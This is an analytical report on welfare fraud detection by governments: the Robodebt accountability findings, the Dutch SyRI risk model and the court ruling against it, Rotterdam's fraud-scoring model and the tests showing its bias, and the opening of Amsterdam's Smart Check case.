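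The court expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (September 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the payment date, which looks optimistic for the individual claims.

### What the inquiries found about individuals

The royal commission reported in July 2023. Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. She was dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal services had done nothing to hinder the scheme. She put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later legal proceedings.

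In September 2024, a public service inquiry into 16 people found that 12 had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It attributed 13 of the breaches to Leon. She had questioned the scheme's legality in 2018, but the inquiry found that she later misrepresented legal advice, failed to brief the Solicitor-General and delayed advice to the minister.

In April 2024, the anti-corruption commission initially decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them. A retired judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner then led an investigation that heard evidence from more than 40 people. The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026, and the government released the sealed chapter later that week.

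| Person | Royal commission's finding in the sealed chapter | Anti-corruption commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Did nothing to ensure that Cabinet knew about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Knowingly acted to mislead the Ombudsman, or in a way that did | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 |
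| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | The same as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly failed to advise in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet; stopped a request for legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
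| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

The two commissions did not fully agree even on Withnell. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he intended to mislead Cabinet, because he may have come to believe that no new legislation was needed.

The commission did not refer him or Wilson for prosecution. Both had made important admissions in its private hearings, but prosecutors cannot legally use those admissions in a criminal trial. The commission thought that without the admissions there would be reasonable doubt about what the two had done and believed.

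The public had known since 2023 that the sealed chapter existed, but not whom it named or what it alleged. Its release let readers compare the two commissions person by person. It also showed that Holmes had sent referrals to the federal police, a legal professional body, the public service commission and the heads of departments. Those investigations had all finished by March 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

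### The disagreement over Morrison

In February 2015 Morrison signed a briefing that described averaging and the need for new legislation. Five weeks later he took a proposal to the Cabinet committee that said no legislation was needed, without explaining why. Under Cabinet's rules, ministers are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, and the royal commissioner, Holmes, concluded that Morrison should have asked what had changed.

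The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not seen a contradiction. Departments often disagreed early on and later resolved their differences, and ministers took the final proposal as the departments' assurance that they had done so. The committee met for hours at a time over several weeks before the budget and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the commission thought it unrealistic to expect him to reopen a legal question that the experts appeared to have settled.

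The anti-corruption commission also argued that it would not have helped for Morrison to ask Social Services. The head of the department would presumably have consulted Wilson, who would have consulted Kimber, and Morrison would have heard that the department now understood why the scheme was lawful. But the royal commission expected that Wilson would have said Human Services had dropped averaging. That answer might have exposed the problem, since Morrison knew that the new approach relied on averaging. The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson still believed at the time that the scheme would not use it. What Morrison would have heard therefore depends on whether Wilson would have checked with Kimber first.

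The anti-corruption commission makes a good case that Morrison was not dishonest, but its suggestion that he was not at fault at all is less convincing. He had agreed in writing to develop new legislation, and he did not need legal training to ask why it was no longer necessary.

The two commissions also disagreed about evidence Morrison gave in 2022. He had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice when people did not respond, and the royal commission found this untrue. The anti-corruption commission found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, but decided it did not need to determine whether anyone had told him so. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the anti-corruption commission's findings showed that his evidence about the practice was not untrue.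 Those findings support his claim that the practice existed, but do not establish that officials told him about it.

### Deception, or a structure in which nobody had to ask

Robodebt may have survived because a few officials deceived the people who could have stopped it, or because the system let everyone assume that somebody else had checked the law.

Withnell's deception in 2015 probably made less difference than the finding against him suggests. The officials he misled discovered the truth before the Cabinet committee met, and they went along with the scheme anyway. If he had been honest from the start, they might have resisted for longer, but they could still have accepted the same argument about a last resort.

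Wilson's deception mattered more. Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, was asking the right question, and a truthful answer would have made it very difficult for him to conclude that the scheme was lawful. Even then, he could only have made recommendations.

The tribunal decisions are the best evidence for the structural explanation, because Human Services could limit their effect without deceiving anyone. It was allowed to accept its losses without appealing, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The people involved still bear some blame. Whoever wrote the May 2018 recommendation understood what an appeal might reveal and treated that as a reason not to appeal.

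The structural explanation therefore accounts for more of the four years, although the two explanations overlap. The anti-corruption commission attributes Withnell's conduct partly to an unrealistic timetable, his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law, and pressure from Golightly. If the rules had required an independent legal opinion, misleading two officials in another department would have achieved very little.

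### What had changed by late 2026

In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption commission that the government had implemented the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. Departments must now use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. A spending proposal must state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on that question.

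As worded, these recommendations require a department to attach any advice it has, but not to get advice. The anti-corruption commission thought the most effective safeguard would be a written opinion from an independent lawyer for every measure of this kind, but it considered the existing recommendations sufficient and made none of its own.

The changes to the tribunal are more substantial. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and Kyrou explained in advance how the legislation was meant to prevent another Robodebt. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law and report systemic problems to ministers, and it can force an agency to attend a hearing. Its president can send an important issue to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must take into account. Kyrou hoped that such a tribunal would have dealt with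 averaging by March 2017, but acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

In March 2026, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek repeated in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The royal commission counted 57. The missing one appears to be an unnumbered item at the end of its list, which would make it harder for governments to withhold Cabinet documents, such as the one that contained the false statement about averaging.

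The royal commission also wanted the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In March, the independent MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for such a framework in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that by September a private member's bill proposed mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review.

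## SyRI: a secret risk model before a Dutch court, 2014–2020

In February 2020, the Dutch government lost a court case over one of its fraud systems, Systeem Risico Indicatie ("System Risk Indication"), or SyRI, which it had chosen to defend, unlike the Australian government, which abandoned income averaging rather than defend it in court. SyRI combined records from several public bodies and flagged people in selected neighbourhoods as possible fraudsters. It was separate from the benefits agency's own risk model for childcare and rent benefit.

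### Matching first, legislating later

SyRI grew out of neighbourhood projects in which several agencies jointly looked for benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal work. One early project, Waterproof, compared the records of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their water use, to find those who did not live where they said they did. The Dutch data protection authority objected that the agencies had neither a suspicion of fraud nor a worked-out risk analysis to justify the comparison. It wanted them to develop a sound risk profile before matching records.

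From 2008 the social affairs ministry's investigators tried to develop such profiles in a secure computing environment called the Black Box. The project's final report found that the profiles had no statistical value for predicting fraud, according to the Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024. One experimental profile used ethnic origin, distinguishing first-, second- and third-generation immigrants. The investigators gave up on new profiles but continued matching records. Between 2011 and 2014 they used a successor to the Black Box in 17 neighbourhood projects, without a legal basis.

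The ministry then wrote a law to provide one. After the Council of State reviewed the bill, the ministry dropped the word "anonymous" from the successor's name because the data were not anonymous. The Council also objected that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of any personal data it left out. The government largely ignored this advice and similar criticism from the data protection authority, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021). Both houses of parliament passed the bill without debate, and it took effect in January 2014.

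### How a SyRI project worked

Municipalities, two national benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could pool 17 categories of data through SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists them in full. The categories covered work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and past penalties, as well as whether someone had health insurance or had to take a civic integration course.

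A project had four main steps:

1. Two or more agencies asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI, and specified the data and the risk model they wanted. The minister took advice from a steering group and announced the project in the official gazette.
2. The agencies sent their records to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles benefit data for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and linked the records.
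3. Software gave each person points for every risk indicator that applied to them. If the total passed a threshold, the foundation restored the person's identity and sent their data to the ministry.
4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate removed apparent false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent risk reports on these people to the agencies in the project, and could also send them to the police or prosecutors on request.

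The codes therefore gave some privacy to people who scored low, whose data the government had to destroy, but none to people who scored high. A risk report could not be the only basis for a penalty, and the agency that received it still had to investigate. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and the government had no duty to tell the person about it. People could ask whether they were in the register, but they had little reason to ask if they had never heard of SyRI.

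### What was in the model

The state kept the indicators, the algorithm and the analysts' method secret, even from the judges, saying that citizens might otherwise adapt their behavior. The organizations that sued described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning, while the state called it a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The Hague District Court could not verify the state's description. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. The evidence does not support confident descriptions of SyRI as self-learning AI.

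Part of the model has since become public. In June 2023 the government released documents after a freedom of information request, and the Tweede Kamer inquiry reprints about fifty indicators from the 2018 version of the neighbourhood model. They form a points list that people could have applied by hand. These are some of them:

| Indicator | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Receives rent benefit for more than one address | 100 |
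| Receives rent benefit but owns a home | 100 |
| On social assistance for five years or more without claiming two extra payments for people on low incomes | 100 |
| On social assistance but has not had local taxes waived | 50 |
| Adult on certain benefits who does not receive the healthcare allowance | 50 |
| Single claimant who uses less than 12 m³ of water a year | 50 |
| Single claimant who uses more than 90 m³ of water a year | 20 |
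| Pays dog tax for three or more dogs | 20 |

Many of the indicators flag contradictions between registers, which is a reasonable way to find both fraud and error. But three in the table give people points for *not* claiming money. The theory was that someone with a hidden income would not need the help. In its note on the five-year indicator, the ministry gives another explanation, that the person is living in dire poverty and not using the support available. Someone who did not know about these entitlements could score up to 200 points, twice the maximum for receiving rent benefit at two addresses.

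The list does not include the number of points that led to a flag or how the analysts chose among the people above that threshold.

The documents make it hard to accept the state's claim to the court that it used verified indicators proven in practice. In 2018, after it had already announced three of the five SyRI projects, the ministry removed 36 indicators from the model, some because they were weak or unreliable. One of the remaining indicators gave points to single people on social assistance who lived alone in a home worth more than €250,000. According to a note beside it, nobody had tested this amount.

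### Choosing the neighbourhoods

The government used SyRI in five projects after the law took effect. Three were in Rotterdam and neighbouring Capelle aan den IJssel, one was in the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem, and the fifth was called G.A.L.O.P. II. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, SyRI produced no leads worth investigating in any of them, and no enforcement followed.

Municipalities proposed the neighbourhoods. They might cite the number of residents on benefits or the fraud that earlier checks had found there, but they did not systematically compare the area with others. Rob Krug, a witness at the inquiry, said a project generally began when a municipal welfare office had the impression that an area had many people on benefits and that a good number of them were lax about the rules. In 2007 the national steering group had asked for more such projects in government-recognized problem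 neighbourhoods. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in such neighbourhoods.

This choice largely decides where a city will record fraud, even if the risk model is perfect. Suppose two districts each have 5,000 people on benefits, of whom 100 are committing fraud. Routine checks find 10 in each district. The city then runs a project in the poorer district and finds another 40 there.

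| | Poorer district | Other district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds | 100 | 100 |
| Found by routine checks | 10 | 10 |
| Found by the project | 40 | no project |
| Frauds on record | 50 | 10 |

The poorer district now appears to have five times as much fraud, which is the selective labels problem applied to whole neighbourhoods. If the city uses these records to choose its next project, it will choose the poorer district again. Even if the other district actually had 300 frauds and routine checks found 30 of them, the poorer one would still have more recorded fraud, with 50 cases to 30.

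It can still make sense to look in areas where many people receive benefits, since a team will find more claims to check there. But a larger number of claimants doesn't show that they are less honest. A city could test its impression by checking a random sample of claims from every district.

SyRI itself can have added little to this cycle, because its five projects found nothing. But the agencies ran 46 neighbourhood projects between 2004 and 2020, many without SyRI, and findings from earlier projects could support a new proposal. SyRI's law also required agencies to report their investigation results so that the ministry could improve the model. Those results would have come only from neighbourhoods already chosen.

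### The judgment of 5 February 2020

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in March 2018. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy organizations, a group representing psychotherapists and their patients, and two well-known writers. The largest Dutch union federation, FNV, joined them.

Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a letter supporting the claimants' case. Such letters are unusual in Dutch proceedings. Alston had also publicly called SyRI part of a "surveillance state for the poor", according to Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken's *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (2021). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think his letter probably influenced the outcome. The judgment mentions him in describing the argument that SyRI discriminated against and stigmatized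 residents.

Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can test it against human rights treaties. The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society".

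The court at first accepted several of the state's arguments. It agreed that fraud undermines support for social security, and that the government should use new technology against it. The state put social security fraud at €153 million, an undisputed estimate, and the court agreed that this and other losses created a pressing need to act. When the claimants argued that SyRI had not worked, the court replied that the state did not have to prove a system's effectiveness in advance.

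The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed, because the report could stay on file for two years and reach the police without the person knowing. It did not decide whether the law described the system clearly enough to count as a proper legal basis, because it thought the law failed the necessity test anyway.

That test required a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. To judge the balance, the court drew on principles from European data protection law, and found two main failings:

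- **Transparency.** The law did not reveal which facts raised someone's risk, how the model worked or how the ministry had validated it. People could not defend themselves against a risk report, and nobody could check whether the model was sound.
- **Limits on data.** Each agency decided for itself whether its own records were necessary. No independent body looked at the whole combination before a project began, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of organizations with an interest in finding fraud.

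The court therefore ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It did not require the state to publish the whole model, because it accepted that other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. This was a sensible compromise. The state had some reason to worry that people would adapt their behavior, since the model relied partly on fraudsters forgetting which registers held their details. But that worry did not justify withholding the model from an independent reviewer, who could have tested it in confidence.

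### What the court left undecided

The court said that SyRI risked making connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or a migration background, but it did not find that the system had discriminated against anyone. Because the model was secret, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough. It also held that using SyRI only in problem neighbourhoods was not necessarily disproportionate.

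Appelman and colleagues welcome the attention to discrimination but worry about treating it as a matter of transparency. A government could publish its model and still send investigators only to poor neighbourhoods. The 2023 documents support this concern because they show what earned people points, but knowing that does not justify choosing Schalkwijk or any other district.

The ruling was narrow in other ways too. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke the European ban on certain fully automated decisions, and it refused to order the state to disclose the model or destroy the data. It also left in place the provision that lets agencies exchange data when they work together against fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment has few formal consequences for other systems, and that a court might approve a similar one if the government were more open about it.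 In April 2020 the government announced that it would not appeal, and it lost little by giving up SyRI, given what the projects had found.

### Why this challenge succeeded

Dutch law lets organizations go to court for the interests they exist to protect, so the claimant organizations could challenge the SyRI law itself without finding someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. This was important because the court dismissed the two writers' claims. They could not show that SyRI had processed their data, which would have been very difficult for anyone because the government did not tell people whose data it had processed.

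The SyRI claimants could get the whole system stopped, whereas parents who objected to a childcare benefit decision and Australians who took a debt to a tribunal could at best get their own case corrected. Secrecy had protected SyRI from individual complaints, but when the state had to justify the law, that secrecy left it without evidence that the safeguards worked.

This route was still slow. The ruling came six years after the law took effect, and the agencies had used SyRI's predecessor in more projects than SyRI itself. The route also depended on organizations willing to pursue a case for almost two years.

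### The law on data sharing partnerships

Soon after the judgment, the government sent parliament the WGS, a bill on data sharing by partnerships of public and private organizations. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1* (2024) reports that the data protection authority advised the Senate to reject an early version because it gave organizations too much power to share personal data. The Dutch technology publication Computable reported that FNV and the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits, feared another childcare benefit scandal.

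The nickname is partly misleading. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the WGS has applied since 1 March 2025 to four existing partnerships, which deal with organized crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex care and safety problems. None has the task of finding benefit fraud. People also receive a notification when the organizations exchange their data, which SyRI's law did not require.

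The critics mainly worried that the government might extend the law. The version before the Senate in 2021 would have let the government add partnerships in other fields, including social welfare, by decree. An amending act of June 2024 (Staatsblad, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024) tightened this power by guaranteeing parliament a role before the government designates any more partnerships. A new version of SyRI under this law would therefore have to come before parliament, which passed the original without debate.

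## Rotterdam: a model trained on past investigations, 2017–2023

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to check people receiving social assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort. Municipalities pay this benefit, and about 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive it. The city eventually showed outsiders almost everything about the model, whereas the state would not show the SyRI model even to the judges who had to rule on it.

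Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organization, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. According to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city later released the model file when it faced possible court action. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead, but officials had accidentally left the underlying records in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. The records contained no names or labels, so the journalists could see what kinds of people were in the data but not who they were or what the investigations had found.

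### How the model scored people

The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Some inputs came from caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a claimant's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how the model combined all the inputs using a technique called gradient boosting.

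The model was built from decision trees. Each tree was a short series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person a woman?", and the answers led to a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds more trees, each fitted to the errors the previous ones left. For example, the first tree might raise the score of everyone under 35. If that is too much for those who live alone, the second tree can lower their scores again. For each person, Rotterdam's model added up the numbers from its 500 trees and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

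A score could therefore reflect the answers to as many as 4,500 questions, and the effect of one trait depended on the others. For example, having a child might change a man's score by a different amount than a woman's.

The city ranked everyone on social assistance by score and treated the top tenth, about 3,000 people, as high risk. It investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Thousands of people with high scores were investigated from 2018 and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. These totals do not show how many of those who lost benefits were still entitled to them. The journalists interviewed Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two who had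 been investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong.

### What counted as fraud

According to the city's own account of the project, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a past investigation was labelled positive if the city had reclaimed any money, stopped the benefit or adjusted it. As written, the rule would include an adjustment that raised someone's benefit. The project team considered predicting deliberate fraud but decided against it because the records often could not show intent.

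The city told Lighthouse Reports that people on social assistance must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to find unreported changes before a large debt built up. This aim is reasonable, and the label suits it fairly well. But the city called the project "benefit fraud analytics" and promised a better chance of catching fraudsters. After critics objected in 2021, the city replied that the model estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it, according to ministerial answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). That description still overstated what the model did, because it had never had a label for fraud.

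The team also had to stop the model from using information that would not be available in practice. The first version made perfect predictions because the data included the outcomes of the investigations. A later version associated living in Suriname or the Dutch city of Breda with breaking the rules. Claimants living there had probably been registered in Rotterdam until an investigator discovered where they really lived and updated the file. The team then wrote software to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation began.

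### Labels from people already under suspicion

The reconstructed files still covered only the people the city had chosen to investigate. Nearly all the early investigations had started with a signal, such as a tip from the public or a record of wages. The city had also carried out themed investigations of whole groups, such as all young men on benefits in one neighbourhood, and some random checks. It trained the model on a mixture of these cases and later added the results of checks that the model had prompted.

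About 50% of the people in the training data had a positive label, compared with 21% in a random sample. The scores were therefore too high to read as probabilities. If the only distortion were the share of positive labels, multiplying the odds by 0.21/0.79 would correct the scores without changing the ranking. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which would become about 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%.

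The data also included too few young people. A representative dataset would have had about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56. The model therefore gave young people high scores based on very few examples.

Selective labels can also create a feedback loop among individuals, like the one among neighbourhoods in the SyRI example. The training data for early versions of the model had one row per person. If the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found a breach. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, and any single check has a 20% chance of finding a breach. The city has checked everyone in group A three times, because of tips and themed investigations, and everyone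 in group B once.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one check finds a breach | 20% | 20% |
| Checks per person so far | 3 | 1 |
| People with a positive label | 488 | 200 |
| Checks per person after the next round | 4 | 1 |
| People with a positive label after the next round | 590 | 200 |

Someone in group A avoids a positive label only if all three checks find nothing, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. A model trained on these labels gives group A higher scores, so the city checks people in that group a fourth time. They now look almost three times as risky as group B, up from about two and a half times, although nobody's behavior has changed. The city could have avoided this distortion by recording every check separately.

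The project team saw signs of such a loop in a 2017 trial. Everyone it investigated because of a high score already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of a randomly chosen group. Some of these entries recorded only a tip. The team asked whether people with many contacts with the city were more likely to commit fraud or just more likely to get caught. It warned that the model would keep selecting the same people and overlook other groups, and that a "self-reinforcing loop" could develop. Its proposed solutions included a separate model for people with no record.

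### How much better than random selection

The trial itself was well designed. The team drew one group at random from the 1,000 people with the highest scores and another from everyone on social assistance. The investigators did not know who belonged to which group.

| | High scores | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| Benefit stopped or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
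| Benefit stopped | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Average amount reclaimed | €2,576 | €3,187 |

The team concluded that the model worked, although a difference in hit rate at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if the model were no better than chance. The high-scoring group had significantly more benefits stopped, but the city reclaimed less money from it per investigation, about €614 compared with €789 in the random group.

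Stopping a benefit saves future payments, so the model could still have been worth using. The team expected it to save about €2 million a year if the city used it for 3,000 checks. However, 8% of the people with high scores seemed to have left social assistance for work or study before anyone could investigate them, compared with 3% of the random group. The team suggested that the model might unintentionally be predicting who was about to leave. If so, some of the benefits the city stopped would soon have ended anyway.

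A later internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Assuming that this refers to the hit rate, and that random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, the results for 1,000 people would be:

| How the city selects 1,000 people | Breach found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 210 | 790 |
| With the model | 315 | 685 |

The model would find 105 more breaches and spare 105 people a pointless investigation. More than two-thirds of those it flagged would still have done nothing wrong, and many of the other 315 would presumably have broken the rules by mistake. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the model raised the hit rate by half. But she was judging how well it ranked people overall, and a model that does this poorly can still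 do somewhat better at the top of the list.

The model concentrated the burden of investigations on certain kinds of people. Random checks would waste more of the city's time, but they would spread that burden across everyone.

### Testing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports first compared the scores of real people in the training data to find out who was in the high-risk group. Parents' share of that group, for example, was 1.7 times their share of the data. This could be because the model gave people higher scores for having children, or because parents differed from other people in other ways.

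The journalists then made two copies of the whole dataset, one in which nobody had children and one in which everyone had one child, and ran the model on both. Nothing else about each person changed, so any difference in the scores had to come from parenthood. People given one child were over-represented by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference between real parents and other people therefore came from related traits, such as having been in a relationship.

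For other traits the effect was larger:

- If everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as if everyone had good Dutch. About 20 of the inputs concerned language.
- If everyone was a woman, it flagged 1.25 times as many people as if everyone was a man.
- If everyone was a mother with money problems, it flagged almost three times as many people as if everyone was a man with the opposite characteristics.
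- If everyone was a migrant mother, it flagged more than 26% of them, over five times as many as if everyone was a single Dutch man.

The journalists repeated the tests on an artificial dataset that resembled the real one and mostly got similar results. Some of the people they invented were unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a young child. They also tested only the 2020 and 2021 version of the model, although 70% of its inputs were the same as in the first version.

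The main limitation is that Rotterdam withheld the labels. The tests prove that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but they cannot show whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. The journalists also could not compare false positive rates for men and women, or for migrants and non-migrants. Even with the labels, they would have needed to know which people the city had selected at random to answer these questions, because its choice of the others reflected whom it already suspected.

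A city cannot justify using language skills to score risk just by showing that they predict breaches of the rules. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to treat people as high risk because of their language. People who read Dutch poorly may be more likely to misunderstand the rules, and an agency could help them without treating them as suspects.

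### A bias test that nobody ran

Rotterdam's programmers had anticipated some of these problems. Their code included a script to check whether any gender, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, and the handbook for its data scientists did not mention it.

The test needed no new data and would almost certainly have shown that the model favoured older people. It would not have tested language directly, so it could have missed the effect that later caused the most concern. It would also have achieved little unless someone had the authority to stop the model over a bad result.

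In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *Gekleurde technologie* that nobody had clear responsibility for the model. The auditors warned that it could produce biased results, for example because it used low literacy, a proxy for ethnic origin. They found too few safeguards against bias and could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices. The city also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. It accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

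In February, the city's internal auditors had called for more transparency and better protection against bias. Within days of the April report, the union federation FNV and a civil rights group asked the council to stop profiling claimants until it was clear whether this was lawful (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). The city suspended the model in mid-2021. It said its own tests had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of inputs four times.

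Oversight worked faster here than it had with the childcare benefit or Robodebt, perhaps because the city could return to random selection without admitting that it owed anyone money. Still, more than three years had passed since the project team described the feedback loop. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public did not get a full picture of how the model worked until 2023.

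### Why removing inputs may not be enough

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of the changes to the inputs in a table based on a letter from the responsible alderman. In 2021 the city removed gender, spoken Dutch and psychological problems that prevented someone from working. It kept the number of children and the age at which a mother had her first child. This last input could still carry a good deal of information about gender.

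Changing what a model predicts can make a much bigger difference. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this for the Earned Income Tax Credit, the largest cash benefit for poor families in the United States. The tax authority, which administers the credit, does not record race, so the researchers estimated race from people's names and neighbourhoods. They found that Black claimants were about three times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

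Unlike Rotterdam's critics, the researchers had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoided the selective labels problem. They used the audits of people who had claimed the credit to train two models on largely the same information that the tax authority has. One predicted how much a person had overclaimed in credits, and the other predicted all the tax the person had failed to report. The researchers then used each model to select the same share of claimants for audit.

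| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to the tax authority's actual pattern. It often selected people who had wrongly claimed a child, a mistake that was more common among Black claimants. The researchers think one reason may be that Black claimants are less likely to be married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The other model mostly selected people who hid business income, and the largest amounts disproportionately involved claimants who were not Black. It also found more money, an average of $10,164 per selected return, compared with $5,952 for the first model.

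The tax authority could therefore produce a large racial disparity without knowing anyone's race, just by choosing which mistakes to look for. Audits of business income cost more, so an agency that wants cheap corrections has a reason to prefer the narrower target. Predicting all unreported tax reverses the disparity, so audit rates remain unequal. Whether that is fairer depends on the definition of fairness used. These results do not show what another label would have done in Rotterdam, and the city would need its own random checks to find out.

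### Rotterdam after the model

By January 2023 Rotterdam was selecting people for these checks at random while it developed a new model, which it expected to use that year. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city would train the model only on past random checks, to keep the bias of earlier selection methods out of the labels. This deals with the selective labels problem but requires continuing random checks that mostly find nothing. The city also planned to use techniques that could explain an individual's score. The new model was still meant to predict unlawful payments of any kind, so its label would separate fraud from error no better than the old one.

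In November 2023 an independent committee published non-binding advice on the Rotterdam case, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). The committee would allow models like Rotterdam's under strict conditions, alongside random checks and selection rules written by experts. It considered boosted trees too complex to explain to the people they select. It accepted age and missed appointments as inputs, but rejected gender, low literacy and the number of children. It would allow more inputs if the city used the checks to help people correct their claims instead of treating them as suspects.

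Rotterdam's audit office later re-examined the city's algorithms at the council's request and was considerably less critical, according to Gemeente.nu. The city adopted its first general rules for algorithms in 2022, and in October 2025 it proposed a revision that took account of the auditors' advice and the European Union's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

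## Amsterdam: an attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model screened new applications for social assistance. Unlike Rotterdam, which wrote a bias test for its model but never ran it, Amsterdam tested Smart Check repeatedly, and abandoned it in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. An investigation can delay payment, and in more than half of cases investigated the city finds nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

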